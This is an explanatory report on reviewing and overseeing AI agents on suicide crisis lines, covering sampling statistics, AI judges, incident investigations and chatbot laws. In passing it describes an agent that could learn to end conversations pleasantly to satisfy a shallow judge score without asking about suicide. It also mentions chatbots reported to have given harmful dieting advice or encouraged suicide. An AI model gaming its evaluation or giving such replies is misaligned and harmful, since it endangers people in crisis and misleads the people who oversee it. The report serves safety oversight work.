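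The supervisor's review should also cover a sample of cases in which the system raised an alert and staff decided not to act. 988's 72-hour review leaves these cases out. They are easy to find in an AI service because the software can log every alert and decision.

An operator should also measure how many people at high risk end up talking to a counsellor, because the losses at each step compound. Suppose the monitor flags 95 of 100 people at high risk, 70% of those accept a counsellor, and 85% of those who accept are still there when the counsellor joins. Only about 57 of the 100 would talk to a counsellor. Raising the monitor's sensitivity to 99% would add two or three people, while raising the acceptance rate to 80% would add about eight.

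## Review of a sample of past conversations

Live monitoring and escalation work only if someone, or some software, notices a problem during the contact. Crisis lines also have reviewers score a small, mostly random share of finished contacts, including some where nobody noticed a problem. This usually comes too late to help the person who got in touch, but it can improve later contacts. The same number of reviews reveals more about an AI agent's ordinary conversations than about those of human staff, but still very little about its rare ones.

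### The 988 rule

SAMHSA's quality plan requires 988 centres to review between 0.5% and 3% of their contacts every month. The Lifeline's administrator assigns each centre a random sample. The centre's reviewers fill in a standard form for each contact, and the administrator's quality team then looks at the results. The network received about 673,000 contacts in July 2025, according to the GAO, so centres would have had to review roughly 3,400 to 20,200 of them that month.

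Each month, 90% of a centre's counsellors should score at least 70%, and the centre's overall score should reach 70% each quarter. If a counsellor falls short for two quarters in a row, the administrator works with the centre on the problem and may take the counsellor off contacts until the scores improve.

In a small state, the rule produces very few reviews. The Mississippi Department of Mental Health's *Mississippi DMH 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers Quality Assurance Plan* reports that the state's two centres answered 15,467 calls, 362 texts and 290 chats in the 2024 financial year, or about 1,340 contacts a month. That means 7 to 40 reviews a month for the whole state. Reviewers look at the greeting, empathy, the crisis assessment, de-escalation, safety planning, referrals and record-keeping. Weaknesses usually lead to feedback, coaching or more training.

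The system was meant for coaching individual counsellors. Jaycox and colleagues quote the network as saying its monitoring form was meant to "facilitate supervision of counselors", and under SAMHSA's plan, centres are to "monitor and coach". A small sample can work for this because bad habits tend to show up often. If a counsellor leaves out the question about suicide in half of all calls, which is the rate observers found on the national line in 2003 and 2004, five reviews have a 97% chance of including at least one of those calls.

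But five reviews can take months. A counsellor who takes 100 contacts a month will have at most about three reviewed, so a monthly score may depend on one unusual conversation. Protocall Services' *A 988 operator, faced with a flood of calls, turns to AI* (2023) describes this problem at a company that answered about 560,000 crisis calls a year and reviewed less than 3% of them. Its chief clinical officer, Brad Pendergraft, said random selection took "a really long time" to give any one person all the feedback they needed.

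Some centres do more than the rule requires. In *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri* (Shields, Adams and colleagues, 2025), a staff member described a 90-day probation in which reviewers check all of a new counsellor's calls. After that, reviewers concentrate on the calls with the highest risk of death, and the counsellor discusses cases with a supervisor every week.

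### What a small sample can find

Random review is much worse at finding rare errors. Suppose a serious error occurs in a share p of contacts. The chance that one randomly chosen contact is free of it is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them all are is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the error at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a service has 10,000 contacts a month and makes the error in one of every 1,000, reviewers who check 1% of contacts have a 9.5% chance of seeing it. Reviewing 3% raises the chance to 26%. The table shows how quickly the chance falls as errors become rarer.

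| Contacts reviewed out of 10,000 | Error in 1 of 100 contacts | Error in 1 of 1,000 | Error in 1 of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.5%) | 39% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 100 (1%) | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 300 (3%) | 95% | 26% | 3.0% |
| 3,000 (30%) | Almost 100% | 95% | 26% |

Reviewers need to read about 3,000 contacts to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs in one in 1,000. If they review 1% of contacts each month, or 100 contacts, this would take 30 months, during which the error would affect about 300 people. These figures assume that reviewers recognise the error whenever they see it. If they recognise it only 80% of the time, 100 reviews have a 7.7% chance of revealing it.

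The same formula gives the highest plausible error rate when reviewers have found no errors. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If reviewers check 100 contacts and find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3%, so as many as 300 of the 10,000 contacts could contain the error. If they check 3,000 and find none, the bound is 0.1%, or ten contacts.

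Reviewing a sample of conversations can miss rare errors, so a month in which reviewers find no problems is weak evidence that a service is safe, whether people or AI answer the contacts. Services staffed by people have tolerated this partly because they have other ways of finding rare errors, such as a counsellor telling a colleague about a bad call.

### One agent instead of fifty counsellors

For the same review effort, a service learns far more about a single AI agent than about any one of its counsellors. If 50 counsellors share 10,000 contacts and reviewers read 100, each counsellor gets two reviews. Two clean reviews only put an upper bound of 78% on that counsellor's error rate. If one AI agent handles all the contacts, 100 clean reviews put an upper bound of 3% on its error rate.

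The 988 thresholds make little sense for a single AI agent, though. A rule that 90% of counsellors should score at least 70% can allow for a few weak performers, because most callers will reach someone else. An agent could average 85% every month and still fail everyone who uses a particular veiled phrase. An operator would need to set a limit for each serious type of error and report how many reviews support the claim that the agent stays below it.

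Each update also reduces the advantage of having a single system. If reviewers read 100 contacts a month and the operator changes the agent every two weeks, each version gets only 50 reviews, and the bound for the current version is about 6%. Older reviews are still somewhat useful if the change was small, but even a harmless-looking change to a model's instructions can make it handle risk worse.

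An operator could sensibly treat an update like a new counsellor on probation, giving the new version a small share of contacts and having people review the first 300 before it takes the rest. At five minutes per transcript, the reviews would take 25 hours, and if they found no failures, the bound would fall to 1%. An operator that finds this too slow could update the agent less often.

Rare situations are still hard to check by random sampling, even if the agent never changes. If 2% of contacts are in Spanish, a random sample of 100 will contain about two of them. If reviewers find no problems in those two, the upper bound on the failure rate for Spanish speakers is still 78%, the same as for one counsellor with two clean reviews, even if the overall figures are good.

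### Generating the reply again

Reviewers can return to a moment in an AI agent's past conversation and see what else the agent might have written, which they can't do with a counsellor. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the reply in the transcript is one of many possible replies. If the agent would answer a certain message dangerously once in 500 attempts, the recorded reply will almost certainly be a safe one.

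The simplest way to estimate how often a model gives dangerous replies to a message is to generate thousands of replies to it, but this is slow when dangerous replies are rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. The researchers take replies from a second model that is more likely to misbehave, then weight each reply by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. They needed 5% as many samples as with plain repetition. If the same ratio held here, 150 replies could give as good an estimate as 3,000.

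*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a second method, which needs only the original model. The method generates many replies in parallel and pauses at intervals to shift effort towards the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end badly.

These methods estimate how often the agent would fail in a situation that the operator has on record. They don't show how often people get into that situation, and they can't cover situations that nobody has thought to examine. They also rely on software to decide which replies are harmful. An operator that rents its model from another company may not have access to the word probabilities that importance sampling requires. The methods are a good way to follow up a worrying transcript, but someone has to find it first.

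### Choosing which contacts to read

A service can find more errors with the same number of reviews by concentrating on contacts where errors are most likely or most harmful. The Missouri centre does this by reviewing its experienced counsellors' most dangerous calls.

In the following example, 500 of 10,000 contacts are high-risk. Five of the high-risk contacts (1%) contain a serious error, as do five of the other 9,500. Reviewers have time to read 300 contacts. The last column gives the standard error, which is how far an estimate of the overall error rate would typically be from the true rate of 0.1%.

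| High-risk contacts reviewed | Other contacts reviewed | Chance of finding at least one error | Typical error in the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 285 | 26% | 0.18 percentage points |
| 56 | 244 | 50% | 0.15 percentage points |
| 200 | 100 | 87% | 0.22 percentage points |

The first row shows what a purely random sample would contain on average. The second uses Neyman allocation, which *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) lists among methods for testing language models on a limited budget. This method divides the reviews in proportion to each group's size multiplied by how much the results vary within it, which gives the most precise estimate of the overall rate. The third row is much better at finding errors but gives the least precise estimate. If the aim is to protect people, the third row is the best choice, because none of the three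 can measure a rate as low as 0.1% with any precision.

The raw error rate from a weighted sample can also be badly misleading. In the third row, reviewers would find about two errors in 300 contacts, or 0.7%, which is seven times the true rate. To correct for this, the service has to count each reviewed high-risk contact as 2.5 contacts (500 divided by 200) and each of the other reviewed contacts as 95 (9,500 divided by 100). The corrected estimate is right on average, but a single error among the other contacts would add almost one percentage point to it.

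The service would therefore benefit from keeping part of the sample fully random, perhaps 100 of the 300 reviews. This part gives a simple estimate that the service can compare from month to month. It also lets reviewers find contacts that the software mislabelled as low-risk, which they would miss if they read only what a monitor model flagged.

Besides risk, length and topic are useful bases for choosing contacts. Language models get worse at detecting suicidal statements as a conversation grows longer, so reviewers should read a larger share of long conversations than of others. They should also read some very short ones, since a person may have left because of the agent's first reply. Certain topics deserve extra attention. Reviewers who had deliberately chosen conversations about food would probably have found the dieting advice from NEDA's chatbot sooner.

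The 988 network uses interpreters for more than 200 languages. An AI agent could reply in many of them without an interpreter, but the service may have no reviewer who can read those conversations. Machine translation would help, though it could lose the same hints that the agent missed. A service that can't review conversations in a language at all has little basis for claiming that its agent is safe in that language.

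### The Protocall study

The other way to deal with small samples is to have software score every contact. The best-known attempt on a US crisis line is a collaboration between Protocall and Lyssn, a company that makes software for evaluating counselling. Lyssn (2023) announced a $2.1 million grant for the project from the US National Institute of Mental Health. Counsellors still answer the calls, and the software scores the recordings afterwards.

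Lyssn's clinical team wrote a manual based on SAMHSA's guidelines, then spent six months rating about 500 calls on ten aspects of suicide risk assessment. Imel, Pace and colleagues (2024) published the results for 476 of these calls, in which the team had labelled all 193,257 statements, about 400 per call. The researchers trained a language model on some of the calls and tested it on others.

On whether the counsellor had assessed risk at all, the model's agreement with the human raters was 98% as high as the raters' agreement with one another. If two people agreed on 85% of calls, for example, a model with that score would agree with a person on about 83%. The 98% is therefore not the share of calls the model judged correctly.

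The model did less well on the details. Its average F1 score (out of 1) was 0.86 for detecting whether specific elements of risk assessment occurred in a call and 0.66 for finding the exact statements. Some elements came up too rarely for the model to learn them well. A supervisor could use the software to see which counsellors often leave out a question, but should listen to the recording before criticising anyone for a particular sentence.

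Four of the researchers own shares in the company, so an independent test would be valuable. The researchers built the model by the end of 2023, and current models may well do better. The study also does not show that the scores help anyone. To test whether they do, the two companies planned a trial with 50 Protocall counsellors, which began in April 2024. Veeva's *The use of voice based AI in 988 crisis counseling* describes a randomised crossover design, in which each counsellor works for one period with the AI feedback and another with ordinary supervision. PlainTrial, which republishes trial records, gives August 2026 as the estimated completion date. The companies do not seem to have published any results yet.

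Pendergraft hoped the software would eventually detect missed opportunities, such as when a caller hints at not wanting to wake up and the counsellor doesn't respond. Detecting these would be much more useful than checking whether the counsellor asked the standard questions. They are also the kind of error that matters most with an AI agent, since an agent can easily ask every standard question.

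NIMH official Stephen O'Connor told WKBW's *A multi-year project looks at how AI can help* that callers "won't even know" the technology is in use, because it doesn't affect the call. That is reassuring about the quality of the conversation, but some callers would object to software analysing what they said in a crisis, and they can't object if nobody tells them. Jen Bollinger, a volunteer counsellor, told the station that AI could help review contacts, particularly text conversations, but she didn't think it could fully replace internal review.

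Federal policy now favours this use of AI. SAMHSA's *FY 2026 Cooperative Agreement for 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Administrator* tells the administrator to promote AI "to scale quality assurance reviews" for itself and the centres, but SAMHSA has to approve any use of AI. These terms apply to Vibrant, which won the contract again in May 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *SAMHSA awards $255M for 988 lifeline administration*. The terms encourage centres to score more contacts with AI but don't require it.

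### What an AI judge can score

AI judges tend to be more reliable about whether something happened than about how well it went. The review *Artificial Authority* describes a test in which GPT-4 rated the relationship between counsellor and client in 859 text counselling sessions. Even with detailed guidelines, its ratings correlated at only about 0.50 with experts' ratings. GPT-4 is now an old model, but human observers had the same difficulty rating rapport on Californian crisis lines.

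In *Validating GenAI feedback in suicide prevention training*, an AI system's scores for 54 training exercises correlated at 0.72 with the average of three human raters. That is fairly strong, but correlation doesn't measure whether the scores are right. A system that scored everyone 15 points above the human average would correlate perfectly with it, and some people who should have failed would pass a 70% threshold.

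An AI judge can also miss failures if it reads only part of a conversation. *Adapting from Downturns* (2026), a study of crisis counsellors' development, used Gemma 2, a small model from 2024, to rate how well text conversations ended. One researcher then compared 50 pairs of conversations and agreed with the model on 47. But the model read only the last six turns, looking for signs such as gratitude or loss of interest from the texter. A texter may warmly thank a counsellor who never asked about suicide. An operator that trained its agent to do well on such a score could get one that ends conversations pleasantly whether or not it has asked about suicide.

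Human raters need checking too. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, which compares AI judges with clinicians, three clinicians independently rated each of 90 chatbot conversations. The researchers measured the clinicians' agreement after every 30 conversations, in case their standards were drifting apart. A service that uses people's ratings to assess its AI judge should do the same.

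### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If an AI judge flags 3% of contacts, the true error rate could be well above or below 3%, because the judge misses some errors and flags some contacts that were fine. The share it flags is:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first part is the errors it catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives:

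true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for AI judges. The correction dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, and epidemiologists have long used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, and flags 3% of contacts, the true error rate is 0.01 divided by 0.88, or about 1.1%. Out of 10,000 contacts, the judge flags 300, of which about 102 contain a real error and 198 are false alarms. It misses another 11 errors. Reporting the raw 3% would therefore overstate the agent's error rate nearly threefold.

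When errors are rare, the result depends heavily on the specificity. The true rate would be 2.2% if the specificity were 99%, and zero if it were 97%, because false alarms would then account for every flag. Below 97%, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to AI reviews of scientific papers, replaces such results with zero.

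A service can only learn the judge's sensitivity and specificity by having people label some of the same contacts. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, a labelled set of 200 good contacts and 100 bad ones would leave a margin of about 2.2 percentage points either way in this example, which is too wide to be useful. With 2,000 good contacts, the margin falls to about 0.8 points. Most of the labelling has to go into contacts where nothing went wrong, because the service estimates specificity from them.

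At that point, the service may not need the AI judge to estimate the error rate. If people reviewed 2,100 random contacts and counted the errors, the margin of error would be about 0.5 points, which is smaller than the judge's margin with the same number of labels. Lee and colleagues also find that an AI judge gives a more precise estimate than human review only under some conditions.

The judge is far more useful for finding errors. If people read the 300 contacts it flags, they will find about 102 errors, compared with three or four in 300 random contacts. The advantage is greater when errors are rarer. If only one contact in 1,000 contained a serious error, the same judge would flag about 209 of the 10,000, including nine of the ten with an error. People reading 300 random contacts would have only a 26% chance of finding even one. A service should therefore use the judge to choose which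 contacts people read, and a random sample to estimate how often the agent fails.

### Checking the judge again after an update

The correction assumes that the judge's accuracy stays the same, but it can change when the agent changes, even if the judge doesn't. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured this accuracy as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator of the formula, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading one model's answers to biology questions and 0.09 when grading another's. These were exam questions, so the difference could be smaller or larger for crisis conversations.

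Fiedler also found a case in which using the same calibration for two models made the better one look worse. Something similar could happen after an update to an AI agent. Suppose the new version writes more smoothly, and the judge therefore catches only 60% of its errors instead of 90%. The true error rate rises from 1.1% to 1.5%, but the share of contacts the judge flags falls from 3% to 2.9%. With the old sensitivity of 90%, the formula gives an error rate of 1.0%. The operator would report a small improvement even though the true error rate had risen by about a third.

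To avoid this, people have to label a new set of conversations from each new version, including some that the judge did not flag. The operators that update most often therefore have the most labeling to do.

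## Complaints, incident reports and investigations after harm

Reviewers who read a sample of contacts can easily miss an error that happens once in 10,000 contacts. If such an error contributes to a death, it may go unnoticed until the investigation. Human staff can then explain what they did, and the service can retrain them or take them off the line. The operator of an AI agent may have a much better record of the conversation, but may never learn that the person died.

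### What a 988 centre must do after a death

Under SAMHSA's quality plan, a sentinel event is an unforeseen incident that involves someone who contacted 988 and leads to death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. An incident that brings the line significant media coverage also counts. The procedure has six steps:

1. The centre tells the Lifeline's administrator within 24 hours of discovering the event, including what may have contributed to it.
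2. The administrator tells SAMHSA within 24 business hours, along with the centre's state where applicable.
3. The centre completes a report form within five business days, or within 24 to 48 hours if there is a continuing safety concern.
4. The administrator reviews the event, asks for any further documents, and writes a summary of the root causes (the underlying reasons it happened) and any corrective action.
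5. The centre receives feedback within five business days of the end of the review, including advice on supporting the counsellor.
6. Every quarter, the administrator sends SAMHSA a report on all the events it has reviewed and what has been done about them.

The plan has no deadline for finishing the review, and the first deadline applies only once the centre knows about the event. Many people contact 988 anonymously, so centres presumably never hear about some of the deaths. The administrator can also start a review after a complaint or a news report.

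### Complaints and sanctions

Every 988 centre must have a complaints policy and report each quarter the number and type of complaints and how it resolved them. If a complaint identifies a counsellor, or a counsellor behaves unprofessionally, the administrator can take the same steps as when a counsellor's review scores stay low, including removing the counsellor from contacts.

A centre that falls short can receive a performance improvement plan, which sets out the problem, what the centre must do and by when, and what help it will get. The grounds include technical faults, poor review scores and a "never event", meaning a preventable error that could seriously harm someone. A centre that answers fewer than 80% of its calls for two quarters in a row may have to cover a smaller area or shorter hours. If a centre doesn't improve, the administrator can extend the plan or remove the centre from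 the network.

### The Veterans Crisis Line case

The Veterans Crisis Line, which callers reach by dialling 988 and pressing 1, belongs to the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and has its own procedures. *A Patient's Suicide Following Veterans Crisis Line Mismanagement and Deficient Follow-Up Actions* (2023), a report by the VA's inspector general, describes a case in which almost every check failed.

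In early 2021, a veteran in their thirties texted the line late one evening. After a 75-minute exchange, the counsellor recorded that the veteran had agreed a safety plan, had not acted on any plans for suicide, and had stayed until the conversation ended normally. The veteran died by suicide less than an hour later.

The texts contradict much of that record. Partway through, the veteran admitted they had not been entirely honest, and described doing something during the conversation that the inspectors and two of three outside experts considered suicidal behaviour. The counsellor suggested distractions and did not ask about it. The veteran also offered to let the counsellor contact a relative nearby, but the counsellor never did. The veteran stopped replying 27 minutes before the counsellor's last message. Some of the veteran's other texts were more reassuring, which may help explain why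 the counsellor underestimated the danger.

The line's guidance told counsellors to consult a supervisor if someone had harmed themselves that day and their current intent was unclear. This depended on the counsellor realising that the person had harmed themselves.

Regular monitoring could have revealed the counsellor's weaknesses earlier. In *Statement of Julie Kroviak, MD*, testimony to Congress from the inspector general's office, Kroviak (2024) explains that the line aimed to monitor 80% of its counsellors at least every two weeks. At that rate, monitors would have reviewed about 50 of this counsellor's contacts in the two years before the death. They reviewed none between January 2019 and February 2022. The counsellor was a trained silent monitor who took contacts as overtime, and the line had no process for monitoring staff on overtime. Reviewers who later examined the counsellor's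 conversations with seven people also found inadequate risk assessment and inaccurate records.

Sampled review could not have filled the gap, because the line had no process for keeping text messages before May 2022, though it had offered text since November 2011. Reviewers had to rely on the counsellor's own summary, which made this conversation look safe. Leaders blamed the delay on a long-running IT project, but the interim solution was for counsellors to copy and paste the texts.

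### How the investigation nearly didn't happen

About ten days after the veteran's death, a relative called the line, angry that nobody had tried to help, and asked for a follow-up. The counsellor who took the call reported the death but did not fill in a complaint form, so nobody called back. The line kept sending letters of care and concern addressed to the veteran for almost three months.

Leaders had planned a root cause analysis but dropped it because they had no record of the texts. They began the analysis 11 months after the death, three weeks after the inspector general announced an inspection. The inspectors had come across the case while reading the veteran's medical record for a different inspection. A relative gave them screenshots of 80 texts the veteran had sent.

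The interviews were less reliable than the screenshots. The counsellor did not remember the most alarming message and said that alcohol had never come up, although the veteran had mentioned it. Before the interview, the line's director of quality and training had told the counsellor to answer only the question asked and "don't volunteer anything extra". The director had also wrongly suggested that the veteran had suffered several head injuries. Months later, the counsellor told the inspectors that the texts had mentioned a brain injury, which they had not.

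The inspector general made 14 recommendations, 11 of them to the crisis line. By September 2024, the inspectors were satisfied that the line had strengthened its monitoring, including of overtime staff, but a recommendation about the leaders' conduct was still open.

The line had also been slow to learn from an earlier death. In November 2020, the inspectors recommended that it set a policy on asking about alcohol and drugs. It updated its procedure in April 2021, about two months after this veteran died. The operator of an AI agent could add a question about alcohol and drugs to the agent's instructions in an afternoon, but would then need to test the new version.

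### Who learns that a user has died

A relative found the veteran on the night of the death, but the VA learned of it only days later, when an employee at one of its hospitals followed up on a referral from the crisis line. The employee could not reach the veteran by phone and asked the sheriff's office to check. An operator whose AI agent only gives out a phone number has no such follow-up. The operator can see that someone has stopped writing, but people also stop because they feel better or have lost interest.

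A rough calculation shows how many deaths an operator might miss. SAMHSA's plan cites a provisional figure of 49,449 suicides in the United States in 2022, or about 15 per 100,000 people. An operator with a million American users would expect about 150 suicides among them each year, even if they were at no more risk than anyone else and the agent had no effect on them. If each person used the service on one day in ten, about 15 of the 150 would die on a day when they had used it.

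A death soon after a conversation doesn't show that the agent did anything wrong. Still, reading those 15 conversations could reveal mistakes that affect many living users. It would take only a few days a year, though finding out which 15 to read would be harder.

An operator could ask users for permission to follow up, and give bereaved relatives an easy way to reach staff. It could also match its users against death records, as researchers did for a Hong Kong helpline. But matching requires names and dates of birth, and people may not contact a crisis service that insists on them.

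Complaints also need to reach staff. A relative may type a complaint into the chat, and an agent that replies with condolences but alerts nobody would repeat the failure at the Veterans Crisis Line. Users may not recognise bad advice. The people who made Tessa's dieting advice public knew a lot about eating disorders.

### What logs show, and whom investigators can interview

A complete log would have settled most of the factual disputes in the veteran's case within hours. An AI agent's log can include every message and its timing, the model version, the operator's instructions, the monitor model's scores and what staff did about any alert. Investigators can also resend the messages to the agent and search other conversations for the same mistake. If they find it, the operator can contact the people affected while there may still be time to help them.

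Investigators can't tell from a log why the agent wrote what it did. When the inspectors asked the counsellor why nobody had contacted the relative, the counsellor said, "We don't involve [family members]", which contradicted the line's guidance. That answer revealed a false belief that the line could correct and that other counsellors might share. If investigators ask the agent for its reasons, it will produce a plausible explanation that may be unrelated to the actual cause. They would have to test the explanation by changing the instructions or the messages and seeing whether the agent's replies change.

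Investigators can still interview the people who chose the model, wrote its instructions, set the threshold for alerts and approved the last update, though some of them may work for another company. NEDA and the company that hosted Tessa disagreed about whether NEDA had approved the change that led to the dieting advice. *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, warns that organisations that license a chatbot may have little insight into its design or control over it, which adds to their risk. A helpline's contract should therefore give investigators access to the logs and to the supplier's staff.

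Operators also need to keep evidence long enough for an investigation. If a service deletes conversations after 30 days to protect privacy, many will be gone by the time a family gets in touch. A friend found Sophie Rottenberg's conversations with ChatGPT months after her death. A reasonable compromise would be to keep conversations involving suicide longer than others and let very few people read them. The operator also needs access to the version of the model used in the conversation, which the developer may have withdrawn by the time of the investigation.

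Better records would not make the investigation independent. The crisis line's director wrote "I wish I could have protected you from this" and appears to have acted partly out of sympathy for the counsellor. Nobody needs to protect an AI agent's feelings, but a company whose main product is at fault may have a much stronger financial reason to protect itself.

### Suspending an agent that serves everyone

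A service with 50 counsellors that suspends one loses 2% of its capacity, and the others can cover by taking about 2% more contacts each. A service that relies on a single AI agent loses all of its capacity if it suspends the agent. If it leaves the agent running during an investigation, everyone who gets in touch may be exposed to the same fault.

The operator has several intermediate options. It can restore the previous version, which helps only if the fault is new. It can send the affected kind of contact to counsellors, if the agent or the monitor model can recognise those contacts. It could also switch to a second agent, built on a different model and tested in advance.

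Each option requires preparation. If the fault affected 2% of the 10,000 daily conversations in the earlier example, counsellors would need 100 hours a day to take over those 200 conversations at 30 minutes each. A service with just enough staff to respond to alerts would have to neglect the alerts to find those hours. It would therefore be under strong pressure to decide that the fault was not serious enough for a suspension.

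Before launch, an operator should decide which failures would lead it to suspend the AI agent, who can order the suspension, and who would respond to users in the agent's place. Other crisis lines may agree to help, but many are already short of staff.

### What the law requires in December 2026

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) noted in June that comprehensive federal AI legislation remained stalled, so most duties come from the states. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into the risks to children who use chatbots as companions, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. The strictest federal rule for crisis support is SAMHSA's requirement that human counsellors answer 988 contacts, but it doesn't apply to helplines outside the 988 network.

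California's main law on "companion chatbots", *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. It covers chatbots that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. An operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, publish its details, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

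From July 2027, operators must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report on their protocols and the number of times they referred a user to a crisis service. That number could rise because more users are in danger or because the software raises more false alarms, and it doesn't show whether anyone got help. The law doesn't require operators to report deaths or serious mistakes, and the report may contain only the information the law lists. The 988 administrator, by contrast, must report every sentinel event it reviews to SAMHSA.

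It is unclear whether the law covers a helpline's AI agent. An agent that remembers people between contacts fits the definition quite well, and the law doesn't exempt charities or crisis services. A helpline whose agent treats every contact as new has a better argument that the agent doesn't sustain a relationship. A helpline might also claim the exemption for bots used only for customer service or a business's operations, but that claim seems weak when the conversation is the service itself.

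A second Californian law, which followed in September 2026, limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators must also assess the risks to children every year and submit to independent audits. The audit reports stay confidential, but the attorney general will publish an annual summary from 2028. These requirements are closer to the outside scrutiny that 988 centres receive, but they cover only children's safety.

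A New York law passed in 2025 requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline (WSKG, 2025). In June 2026, legislators approved a stricter bill on chatbots that discuss mental health with minors, and it went to the governor (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, 2026).

MultiState counted twelve states with companion-chatbot laws by mid-2026, all of which required a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Georgia's and Washington's laws also cover self-harm related to eating disorders, which would be relevant to a chatbot like Tessa. Washington's and Oregon's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Most of the laws exempt software whose main purpose is not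 companionship, which could exclude a helpline's AI agent. But several define a companion chatbot partly as one that asks personal or emotional questions unprompted, which a crisis line's AI agent has to do.

Illinois bans AI from therapeutic communication with clients in therapy or psychotherapy settings, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Nevada also restricts AI in mental health care. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) describes both laws as regulating licensed services, but many crisis counsellors are unlicensed volunteers. A helpline that called its agent a therapist would take a much greater legal risk than one that offered only someone to talk to.

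| Rule | Whom it covers | Main duties | Does it cover a helpline's AI agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 988 quality plan | 988 centres and their administrator | Use human counsellors; report sentinel events | Yes, by barring it from answering 988 contacts |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Refer suicidal users; report the number of referrals from July 2027 | Probably, if it remembers users |
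| California's SB 1119 | Operators of companion chatbots, to protect children | Alert parents; assess risks; undergo audits | Possibly, if minors use it |
| New York's companion law | Operators of AI companions | Disclose that it is AI; refer suicidal users | Unclear |
| Illinois's therapy law | Therapy and psychotherapy settings | Keep AI out of therapeutic communication | Only if crisis support counts as therapy |

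A helpline outside the 988 network could therefore comply with SB 243 in full without ever investigating a death.

### Lawsuits as investigations

Bereaved families have had to sue to find out what happened. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records and make its employees answer questions under oath, much as the inspector general could demand records and interviews from the Veterans Crisis Line.

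The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. There seems to have been no public verdict or settlement by December 2026, but the case has already influenced the law in California, which named SB 1119 after him. A photograph in Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows his mother holding his picture at an event the day the governor signed it.

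Other families have also sued. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reports a suit that a Canadian mother filed in a US court in June. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The cases are recent, and the complaints give only the families' side.

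Lawsuits can reveal a lot, but they are a poor substitute for a sentinel-event review. They depend on a family that finds the conversations, suspects the chatbot and is willing to spend years in court. A 988 centre has to submit its report within days, while other people may still be at risk from the same mistake. A company defending itself also has good reason to admit as little as possible. The inspectors criticised the director's advice to the counsellor, but many lawyers would tell a witness the same thing. If the parties settle, the public may never learn what went wrong.

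The threat of damages can still encourage operators to prevent harm, because an error that an agent repeats with many people can be expensive. If an agent failed to give 200 people the referral that SB 243 requires, and all of them could show that this had injured them, they could claim at least $200,000 in total. But operators worried about lawsuits may also prefer to keep fewer records, and SB 243 doesn't say how long they must keep conversations.

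## Whether the remaining staff can supervise the AI

Every safeguard for an AI agent ends with a person who must decide, for example, whether to act on an alert or suspend the agent. Nobody seems to have studied staff who do this on a crisis line, so most of the evidence comes from hospitals and psychology laboratories. It suggests people often do such work badly unless the service designs the job carefully.

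### Trusting the software too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system and discount evidence that it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains that people may follow wrong advice from the software, or fail to act because it didn't prompt them. A reviewer on a crisis line might dismiss an emergency that the monitor rated as mild, or skim past a dangerous passage that it hadn't highlighted.

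*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments on both errors. In one, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, a far higher rate than in real products, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary work.

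The other experiment is more relevant to a monitor that misses something. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the software failed to flag a cancer, their median sensitivity was 39%, compared with 71% when they worked unaided. The study was small, but it suggests that staff who read unflagged conversations may notice fewer problems than they would without a monitor.

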